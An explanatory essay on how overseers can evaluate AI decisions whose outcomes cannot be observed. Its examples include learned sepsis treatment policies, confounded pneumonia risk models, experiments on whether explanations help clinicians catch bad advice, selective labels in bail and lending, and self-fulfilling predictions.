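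With so few matches, a few large weights can dominate the estimate. The basic method gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which keeps the estimate within that range but introduces bias. The learned policy appeared to outperform the doctors under one weighted method that also used a model of how patients respond. Another weighted method, which used no such model, showed no clear advantage for the learned policy and ranked never treating anyone above every other policy. Only patients who received neither drug can match a no-treatment policy, and they were less ill to begin with.

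Jeter and colleagues, who criticized the AI Clinician, had pointed out the same oddity. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the bias towards healthy patients could not explain their system's score, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. That is a good answer to the charge that the AI Clinician had learned to undertreat, but it does not settle whether the patients whose treatment matched its advice were representative in other respects.

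The team had also softened the policy for the evaluation, so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and other actions 1% of the time. This kept every patient's weight above zero. But if the 1% is split evenly among the 24 other actions, a single mismatch makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would, assuming doctors chose both actions equally often. Nearly all of the information still comes from patients whose treatment closely matched the policy's recommendations.

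Komorowski and colleagues also supported their system by noting that doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 patient groups. This shows that most of the advice was not exotic. But 5% is a low threshold for a sequence of decisions, because if doctors took each recommended action 5% of the time, only about one patient in 8,000 would receive three in a row.

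They also used their model to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, and actual mortality was 22.5%. This close match shows that the model reproduces what happened when doctors chose the treatment, but it doesn't test what would happen if the AI chose. A model could match actual mortality this closely in either of the two hospital worlds.

Gottesman and colleagues recommend staying close to what doctors already do and letting a policy suggest several treatments with different levels of confidence, so that more past patients' records can be used to evaluate it. Some later policies, such as the one in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, are explicitly designed to be evaluable. The drawback is that such policies are less ambitious. In their 2019 guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues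 concluded that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments.

### Interpretability as a fall-back

No statistical test can establish that the records contain every confounder. For this problem, Gottesman and colleagues call interpretability "one fall-back when we don't have quantitative options". They suggest asking expert clinicians whether the patient summary the system uses seems reasonable or leaves out something important, and checking whether the policy depends on clinically irrelevant inputs.

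Doctors can catch some errors without a trial. For example, they can see that withholding treatment from the sickest patients is a bad sign. Researchers have since made such checks more systematic. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis resuscitation to assess the safety of the AI Clinician. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes an audit that changes a patient's readings in controlled ways and compares the policy's response with treatment guidelines. It argues that the usual scores measure how well a policy imitates doctors and cannot show whether it follows clinical principles.

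A policy that passes these checks agrees with current medical opinion, which in sepsis is an uncertain guide to survival. Komorowski and colleagues note that randomised trials found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets. They also cite evidence that improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in the short term can lead to worse survival later. An expert reviewer could therefore approve every step of a rule for raising blood pressure even if following it would increase deaths.

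### An exact answer about a model

Off-policy evaluation gives uncertain estimates, so Gross's 2026 study instead used a model checker to compute exact survival probabilities. It did this on ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark with 716 patient states, an artificial starting state and 25 actions.

In that model, the best possible policy gives a survival probability of 0.8751 and the worst gives 0.633. Gross trained a neural network that matched the best. The network was first trained to copy the optimal policy, then trained further with a filter that replaced any suboptimal action with an optimal one, so its high score is unsurprising.

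"Exact" means that the calculation adds no sampling error. If patients really moved between the 716 states with the stated probabilities, 87.51% of them would survive under this policy. The probabilities come from records dating from 2001 to 2012, processed as they were for the AI Clinician, so any hidden confounding in those records affects the probabilities too. Treatment standards may also have changed since then. The 2018 value of 70 also came from a model built from MIMIC-III records, and computing it without rounding or sampling error would not have made it more believable.

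Gross calculated that no treatment policy in the benchmark can keep the share of patients who reach severe organ dysfunction below 44%. This limit has been proved only for the benchmark, so it may not hold for real sepsis patients. The benchmark's creators say that nobody should use it to guide medical practice.

The most useful finding was still that the policy relied on past doses. Removing the patient's fluid dose over the previous four hours from the policy's inputs lowered survival more than removing any other input, and a second method ranked that input as the most important in 93.4% of states.

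Gross suspects that the policy merely extends earlier dosing. A milder possibility is that the network uses the previous dose partly to identify the current state, since each state in the benchmark has one fixed set of readings. Either explanation gives a clinician reason to distrust the policy outside the benchmark, but a clinician can't tell from either how many real patients would live or die under it.

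### A larger study of a simpler decision

The strongest recent evidence for a learned rule concerns a narrower question, which is when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for septic shock patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first one. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. Every hour, the rule either recommends starting vasopressin or does not.

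The rule would have started the drug in 87% of the outside patients, compared with the 31% who received it, and typically when they were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. Where doctors' hourly decisions agreed with the rule, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%). Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between patients, so this is better evidence than a simple U-shaped curve.

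The researchers also checked whether the method would find effects where none should exist. For instance, agreement with the rule should not predict whether a patient dies in an odd- or even-numbered hour, and they found no significant association.

Still, among the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors started it, only 14% received it in the hour the rule chose. The data also didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought that source under control. The researchers calculated that a hidden factor could explain the whole result if it was associated with both mortality and agreement between treatment and the rule by a ratio of about 1.46. A factor such as how quickly surgeons drained an abscess could plausibly have associations that strong.

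The result was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they gave equal weight to each part of the reward, which combined survival with measures such as blood pressure and lactate. Longer steps could blur a real benefit from good timing, so this does not refute the finding. But an overseer has no independent way to tell which version of the analysis is right.

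Other work on sepsis has found the same sensitivity. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* varied the length of the time steps, the input measurements, the reward and the random seed, and found that each could significantly change the policy a standard algorithm learned. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that the AI Clinician's four-hour steps were "quite coarse", and called them a compromise between the available data and the need to follow sudden changes.

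Even two very simple policies can be hard to rank. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) used MIMIC-III patient records to compare always giving intravenous fluids with never giving them, scoring each policy on a measure of organ failure where lower is better. A standard estimator gave the policies scores of 66.3 and 67.2, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals. A new estimator, designed for data in which some actions are hidden, gave 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals well apart. Anyone can understand the rule "always give fluids", but whether the records show it to be better depends on which assumptions about the missing information are correct.

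### Has a learned policy reached a randomised trial?

As of December 2026, no known randomised trial has tested a sepsis treatment policy learned from records. In 2019, Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and said it needed prospective testing. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses their rule at the bedside.

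The AI Clinician has moved towards bedside use in small steps. According to the trial listing on Syfrah, its recommendations first run in "shadow mode", which means that the doctors on duty do not see them. Researchers can then compare the system's advice with the doctors' decisions. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations*, last reviewed in June 2026, lists this as an observational study with an estimated 15 participants. Such a study can reveal faulty data feeds and strange advice, but it cannot show how the advice would affect patients because nobody acts on it.

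In the next step, doctors in four intensive care units in England would see the system's recommendations. MedPath lists the *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* as not yet recruiting, with a target of 64 participants. The study would test whether the system can run in real time, in preparation for a large randomised trial that would measure patient outcomes. Most other AI models for intensive care also remain in development or validation, according to *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review of precision medicine in critical care.

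Ordinary trials are testing part of what the vasopressin rule recommends. Veeva's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* describes a randomised pilot at the Cleveland Clinic with an estimated 300 patients. A larger trial, listed in BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, has enrolled 2,050 patients and is due to finish in December 2027. It compares adding vasopressin once other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute with adding it at a higher threshold.

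If the lower threshold saves lives, that would support the learned rule's general tendency to start earlier, but it would not show whether the rule's hour-by-hour choices are better than a simple fixed threshold.

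## What do people gain from seeing how a decision was made?

No trial has yet shown whether a learned sepsis policy helps patients. But people who examined such policies found good reasons to distrust them, such as minimal treatment for the sickest patients and, in Gross's study, heavy reliance on earlier doses. Inspection can therefore keep a bad rule from reaching patients even when there is no outcome data. The best-known example is a set of pneumonia models from the 1990s.

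### The asthma rule

A large project in the mid-1990s tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that weights each patient's characteristics and adds them up. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

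Another system in the project learned rules that people could read. One rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. The asthmatics in the data did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked very well. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

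But the project wanted to use the predictions to decide which patients to admit. A hospital that followed the rule could have sent asthmatics home without the care that had made them appear to be at low risk.

The rule stood out because doctors expect asthma to make pneumonia more dangerous. To explain it, they also had to know how hospitals treated patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues list 46 characteristics for each patient, and intensive care is not among them, so nobody could have found the cause from the rule and its inputs alone.

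The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining without asthmatics, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, even though it was less accurate. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one number.

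Reading the rule was enough to reject it for admissions, but not to work out the correct asthma weight. An expert can set the weight to zero or make it positive, but its right size depends on how many asthmatics would die without intensive care, and the records contained relatively few who had gone without it.

### Which confounded rules would pass?

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. For each patient characteristic, a graph shows how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and the model adds up these contributions. It was slightly more accurate than the alternatives, with an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are much harder to read.

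In the new model, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, that these patients get earlier and more aggressive care. The researchers in the original study had not recognised the lung disease and chest pain patterns, although they were working with readable rules and had already found the asthma problem. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) adds heart disease and an obstructed airway to the conditions that appeared to lower risk.

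All of these patterns contradict what a doctor would expect. A confounded pattern that agrees with expectations is much harder to notice, and the same model contains some candidates:

| Pattern in the model | Would a doctor expect it? | Possible hidden cause |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers risk | No | Intensive care |
| A history of chest pain lowers risk | No | Earlier, more aggressive care |
| Risk rises at about age 86 | Yes | Doctors may treat the oldest patients differently |
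| Risk is lower if nobody measured blood urea | Yes | Doctors skip the test for patients who look healthy |

Suppose 20% of patients over 85 die with the treatment they usually get, but only 12% would die if doctors treated them as aggressively as younger patients. The model would learn the 20% figure. That rate seems reasonable for their age, so a reader would have little reason to suspect that better treatment could prevent many of the deaths. Caruana and colleagues suggest that older patients may be treated differently, but they also say that the rise at 86 could be an artefact of the model.

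Whether a pattern is an error also depends on how people use the model. Caruana's 2022 slides describe the unrepaired pneumonia model as correct for insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatics will die under the care they currently receive, and the model predicts that well. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen if that care changed. The graphs are the same in both cases, and Caruana and colleagues warn against reading them as showing cause and effect.

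### Reviewing the evidence behind a policy

A table of recommended doses for 750 patient states gives a doctor little to react to. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) instead examines what the model behind the policy predicts for individual patients. The researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician using 20,090 intensive care admissions and looked for surprising cases, where either the policy recommended much more aggressive treatment than doctors usually gave or the model predicted much better outcomes than the patients actually had. They then simulated five possible courses for each chosen patient and compared them with the medical notes.

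One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors most often gave patients in her state 30 ml of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor, but the policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor. Ji and colleagues say this would probably have increased her risk of fluid on the lungs.

The strange advice came from six patients in the training data. They were the only patients in that state who had received the recommended treatment, and all of them survived. Of the 161 who received the most common treatment, 148 (92%) survived. If both treatments were equally good, six out of six would survive about 60% of the time (0.92⁶), so this was very weak evidence that the recommended treatment was better.

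Another patient had advanced lung cancer and died after he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. In all five simulations, he was still alive after 90 days. Ji and colleagues concluded that the model might lack information about underlying conditions such as cancer, which affect treatment and survival.

These cases led the researchers to check the whole dataset. Among the simulated patients who left intensive care and survived, 52.8% were still on vasopressors in their last four-hour step, compared with 4.9% in the training records. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs before discharging them from intensive care. The error arose partly because the records stopped after 20 steps and the data processing treated every unfinished stay as if it had ended there. The model had therefore learned that even critically ill patients might leave at any moment.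 An earlier check by the AI Clinician's creators had compared average lengths of stay, which can hide this kind of error.

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, developed a different way to use clinicians' knowledge. Their method finds the individual records that most affect a policy's estimated value. The influence of record j is the change in the estimate when an analyst leaves that record out:

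Iⱼ = V(without record j) − V(with all records)

Gottesman and colleagues had a clinician review any record whose removal changed the estimate by more than 5%. Among 6,863 treatment steps from 346 intensive care patients with low blood pressure, the method flagged six. One, whose removal changed the estimate by 29%, showed a sharp drop in blood pressure that nobody had treated. An intensive care doctor saw that the patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and afterwards, and judged the drop to be a measurement error or a harmless dip. In another case, the doctor suspected that a wrong timestamp had made treatment appear to come too late. After the researchers corrected these two records, neither had a large influence on the estimate.

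This method finds individual bad records, but hidden confounding can distort an estimate without making any one record stand out. In the earlier drug example, 200 of the 500 untreated patients died. Leaving out one of those deaths lowers the estimated death rate from 40% to 39.9%, a relative change of 0.3%. The method would flag nothing in either world, even though the estimate in world B is 250 deaths too low. Gottesman and colleagues warn that an evaluation can fail in ways their checks do not cover.

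### Do readable models help people catch mistakes?

Those reviewers were specialists looking for faults. Researchers have also tested whether people notice errors while using a model for another purpose, in experiments where the researchers know the right answer.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with help from a model that used two or eight features. Some participants could see the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its formula, even though following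 the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had overloaded people with information. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than before. In the fourth, a note pointing out unusual apartments almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula. The harm seems to come from how people encounter the information, which designers can change. But someone has to know that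 a case is unusual before they can write such a note.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to identify the causes of patients' breathing failure. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Predictions from an ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when the clinicians also saw an explanation.

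The researchers also showed the clinicians deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Some predictions came with explanations in the form of heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most affected the prediction. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse with explanations to 7.2 points better, so a moderate benefit remains possible. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a heatmap that clearly highlighted areas outside the lungs, because the model was responding to signs of age such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in that patient, who did not have it.

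*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed for 16 sepsis patients. The doctors prescribed sometimes unaided and sometimes after seeing other doctors' doses, the dose recommended by the AI Clinician, or the AI's dose with a ranking of the inputs behind it. The AI's advice changed fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml per hour without the ranking and 85 ml per hour with it. For vasopressors, the change was the same either way.

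The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness also did not predict how closely they followed the advice. Surveying people on whether they like an explanation may therefore be a poor way to learn how it affects their decisions. Nagendran and colleagues did not measure whether doctors rejected bad advice, since nobody knows the best dose for these patients.

### Have newer studies changed the picture?

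In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic setting, a simulated ward with a patient mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. The researchers wrote all the AI advice and made some of it dangerous, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. The 38 doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting the cases in which they asked for a senior opinion.

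This is encouraging, but the doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Because there were twice as many safe recommendations as unsafe ones, about 41% of the advice they stopped was safe. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors showed that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but didn't look more at the explanations beside them. They may have recognised a dangerous dose from their own knowledge, without needing to see how the AI had reached it.

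In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied less obvious errors. They gave 228 US critical care doctors difficult cases and compared three ways of presenting advice from a real model. Five sepsis experts had rated the possible treatments beforehand.

| Advice shown | Share of decisions rated optimal | Expected share if doctors had always followed the advice |
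|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Several options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw one recommendation did much better than if they had simply followed it. When the advice was poor, they often chose a similar treatment that the experts rated more highly. Some said the advice made them think harder about the patient. However, none of the three advice formats differed significantly from no advice, and the study did not test whether explanations help.

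The experiment also uses experts' ratings in place of patient outcomes, although expert opinion is an uncertain guide to survival in sepsis. Any such experiment has this limit, because researchers need an accepted answer before they can count errors.

Research on medical images has produced results similar to those of the earlier experiments. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a more favourable result, but all the AI advice in that study was correct. The study therefore shows that explanations can help people accept good advice, but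 not whether they help people reject bad advice.

The evidence so far gives little support to the idea that explanations reliably alert readers to mistakes. It mostly concerns formulas, heatmaps and rankings of inputs. None of these studies tested a current language model that can answer a doctor's follow-up questions. Such a model might do better, or it might make bad advice more persuasive.

### How well do people predict the effects of things they understand?

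Even a reader who understands a proposal perfectly may find it difficult to predict its effect. Technology companies have good data on this because they run A/B tests, which randomly show some users a new version of a product and others the old one. Kohavi, Crook and Longbotham (2009), in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft*, reported that only about a third of the ideas in well-designed tests improved the measure they targeted. The teams had built these features and could inspect every part of them, and they presumably tested only ideas that seemed promising.

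*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman et al., 2021) tested 54 programmes for encouraging exercise on 61,293 members of a US gym chain. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits while they ran. The content of a programme, such as a small reward for returning after a missed workout, is as easy to understand as any treatment rule, but impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.

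People can still foresee some effects without a trial, such as a website losing sales when its payment button stops working. But most of the ideas in such tests have modest effects, and so do many medical treatments. A doctor could not confidently predict a change of two or three percentage points in sepsis mortality from reading a rule, even though a change of that size would matter a great deal.

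People can also misjudge an effect while experiencing it. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

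The developers had seen the AI's suggestions and the code they finally accepted, and they knew roughly how long each task had taken. But they could not see how long the same task would have taken without AI. The counterfactual outcome was missing here too, even though the result arrives within hours and is much easier to measure than survival. METR (2025) later wrote that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

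That slowdown applied to early-2025 tools and is now out of date. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the first trial (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new participants (interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR thinks it likely that AI tools were speeding up open-source developers by late 2025, but it could not measure the gain reliably.

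The follow-up ran into a problem because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports that it covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and that 30% to 50% of the developers withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them unaided. If AI helped most on those tasks, the trial would have underestimated AI's benefit. Some developers reported very large gains, but METR warns that such estimates can be quite unreliable. People who come to depend on a system may therefore be unwilling to do the unaided work needed to measure how much it helps.

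### Reasons to inspect that need no forecast

People also inspect decisions for reasons other than predicting outcomes. Someone who is refused a loan may want to know whether the bank used the wrong income figure. If it did, they can contest the decision without showing that they would have repaid the loan. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that a regulator asking why somebody was denied a loan has different needs from a manager using a model to make business decisions. They also point to European data protection law, which requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions.

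Seeing how a decision was made also helps developers debug a model. Caruana and colleagues noticed a strange shape in their model's heart rate graph and found that the dataset contained no recorded rates between 40 and 120, apparently because somebody had coded them all as zero, meaning normal. The review *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that relied partly on whether a priest had visited. Its predictions could become wrong if visiting habits changed, even if patients' health did not. A developer can investigate both problems without estimating how many lives a repair would save.

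However, explanations do not always locate the fault. According to *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025), the inputs that contribute most to a model's correct predictions may also contribute most to its mistakes. Developers then have to compare many correct and incorrect predictions to find the difference. They can confirm that a repair removed the priest's visit from the model, but they need outcome data to tell whether patients are better off.

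Records of how a system reached a decision can also help people assign responsibility. For example, a hospital's rule might permit a vasopressor only below a certain blood pressure. If the system recommended one above that pressure, the developer is responsible for the error, whether or not the patient recovered. If the system followed the rule, a reviewer would look instead at the people who approved the rule. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, treats accountability and performance on outcomes as separate questions to ask before trusting an AI tool.

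These are strong reasons to make decisions inspectable even when their effects are unknown, but inspection provides only part of what people want from accountability. If a patient dies, the family can use the records to find out whether the system broke its rules. But deciding whether its advice killed the patient requires judging whether the patient would have lived with different treatment.

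## Which other AI decisions cannot be checked by their results?

The hospitals in the sepsis studies knew whether each patient had lived, but a bank that refuses a loan cannot see whether the applicant would have repaid it. Outside medicine, four conditions commonly keep an overseer from seeing a decision's results, and a single decision can meet several of them.

| Condition | Example | What the overseer lacks when approval is due |
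|---|---|---|
| Past decisions determined whose outcomes anyone could record | Bail and lending | Outcomes for the people turned down |
| Results take years | Education and housing policy | Results of any kind |
| The choice happens once or cannot be undone | Evacuating people from a volcano | Similar cases to average |
| Acting on a prediction changes the outcome | A prognosis that guides treatment | The outcome without the prediction |

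### Outcomes that exist for only some people

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave the problem in bail and lending its name. "Labels" is the machine-learning term for recorded outcomes. The paper's main example is a judge who decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Only a defendant who goes home can fail to return to court.

Suppose judges released 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of the 700 missed court. A proposed rule would also release 700 people, but it would detain 100 of those the judges released and free 100 of those they detained. If 50 of the 100 people it would detain had missed court, the rule would prevent those 50 failures. The 100 people it would free were detained, so they have no recorded outcomes, and anywhere from none to all of them might miss court. The total under the rule would be between 90 and 190,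 compared with 140 now, so the rule could be better or worse than current practice. If a rule freed all 300 detainees, the records would contain no outcomes for any of the people it treated differently.

D'Amour, a researcher at Google DeepMind, ran into the same problem while consulting for a microlending company as a student. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that it was easy to check the AI when it would have refused a loan that the loan officers made, because the repayment data showed whether the borrower defaulted. But when the officers had refused a loan that the AI would have made, there was no repayment data to check.

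This makes the feedback one-sided. A bad loan costs the lender money and appears in its accounts, but refusing someone who would have repaid mostly hurts the applicant and leaves no record of the mistake. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that standard benchmarks measure a model's error only on people approved in past decisions. A credit model could therefore score well on former borrowers and still be badly wrong about the applicants a bank usually rejects. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how such missing outcomes limit what anyone can learn about the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and fairness.

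Lakkaraju and colleagues solve part of the problem with a method they call contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge released 900 of 1,000 defendants, and a strict judge with a similar caseload released 700. An analyst has the algorithm pick the 200 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to detain. The outcomes of the remaining 700 are all known, so the analyst can compare them with those of the strict judge's 700. This works even if the judges noticed things that nobody recorded. But it cannot show what the 100 people the lenient judge detained would have done if released.

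### A transparent bail formula on trial

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of a bail formula in Dane County, Wisconsin. The formula combines scores based on criminal history and age to recommend either cash bail, which the defendant deposits to be released, or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return. The formula is deterministic, so anyone with the inputs can work out its recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

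In 943 cases the judge decided without it. The judge and the formula disagreed in 284 of them:

| | Formula recommends signature bond | Formula recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge chose cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The researchers could see what happened after a signature bond for the 195 people whom the formula would have treated more harshly than the judge did, but not for the 89 whom it would have treated more leniently. Suppose cash bail is right for anyone who would otherwise commit a new crime and wrong for everyone else. Then either the judge or the formula erred in each of the 89 cases, but nobody knows which.

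Those 89 cases can shift the comparison by at most 89 errors in either direction. If x of the 195 people went on to offend, the formula made 195 − 2x more errors than the judge in that group. So if x is below 53, the formula made more errors overall, whatever those 89 people would have done.

D’Amour gives the general version for a single group of decisions. Let ℓ be the cost of demanding bail needlessly, relative to the cost of releasing someone who offends. The uncertainty about the difference between the judge and the formula then has this width:

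U − L = (1 + ℓ) × Pr(judge demands cash, formula does not)

If both kinds of error count equally, this is 2 × 89/943, or about 19 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by combining both groups in the trial. They found that following the formula alone would produce significantly more errors than the judge made, both about who would miss court and who would commit a violent crime. Showing the judge the formula's recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

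The researchers could reach this conclusion because the formula was mostly harsher than the judge. An equally readable but mostly more lenient formula would have left them without outcomes for far more cases.

### Results that come too late

In the mid-1990s, the US government's Moving to Opportunity experiment used a lottery to offer poor families housing vouchers to use in better-off neighbourhoods. About a decade later, researchers had found little effect on earnings or on children's test scores. *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) then used tax records to find that children who had moved before the age of 13 were earning about 31% more in their mid-twenties than similar children whose families had not received the offer.

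If an AI system had recommended these vouchers in 1994, an overseer could have followed its reasoning in an afternoon, but the evidence on earnings took about twenty years. Results after ten years would have misled the overseer, because the early findings suggested the wrong conclusion. Hidden confounding did not cause this problem, since the experiment was randomised. Developers now replace AI models within months, so an overseer who has to approve a model today would learn little about it from a result that takes decades.

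Delay also affects which uses of AI spread. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, note that the first widely adopted systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. They argue that human time and slow feedback limit checking, while the cost of producing the work keeps falling. Their theoretical economic model predicts that companies will increasingly deploy systems without checking them, because they collect the gains while other people bear much of the risk. The paper's evidence about early adoption does not test this prediction.

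### Choices that happen once

In 1976, the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated about 70,000 people for months because of unrest at the volcano La Soufrière. The major eruption they feared never came. The decision to evacuate may still have been right, since a modest chance of a disaster can justify an expensive precaution.

Suppose one AI system puts the chance of a deadly eruption at 10% and another puts it at 1%. The authorities might reasonably order an evacuation on the first forecast but not on the second. If the volcano then stays quiet, the evidence favours the second forecast by only 1.1 to 1, because the second system gave that result a probability of 99% and the first gave it 90%. If ten unrelated volcanoes with the same pair of forecasts all stayed quiet, the evidence would still favour the second system's forecasts by only 2.6 to 1 (1.1¹⁰).

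An overseer would soon learn which system to trust on frequent questions, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, but a government may face only one or two dangerous volcanoes in a generation. If a choice is also irreversible, the overseer cannot switch to the alternative later and compare. For example, an AI company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall the copies to find out what would have happened if it had kept the weights private.

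### Predictions that change what they predict

Results can be misleading even when they arrive quickly and for everyone, because a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients as likely to die. With the usual treatment, 60% of the flagged patients and 10% of the others would die. If doctors see the flag, decide that aggressive treatment is futile and withhold it, 90% of the flagged patients die. If they give those patients extra care instead, 30% die.

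| What doctors do with the flag | Deaths per 1,000 patients | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 200 | 0.75 |
| Withhold treatment | 260 | 0.83 |
| Give extra care | 140 | 0.63 |

AUC measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, with ties counting as half. The model's AUC is highest when its use causes 60 extra deaths and lowest when its use saves 60 lives, so an overseer who monitored only AUC would keep the harmful version.

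Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, characterise models that harm patients in this way while still distinguishing well between those who live and those who die. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 60% of the patients it gives a 60% risk of death do die. They show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it is useless for treatment decisions, because using it has not changed outcomes. Yet hospitals commonly treat stable calibration as a good sign.

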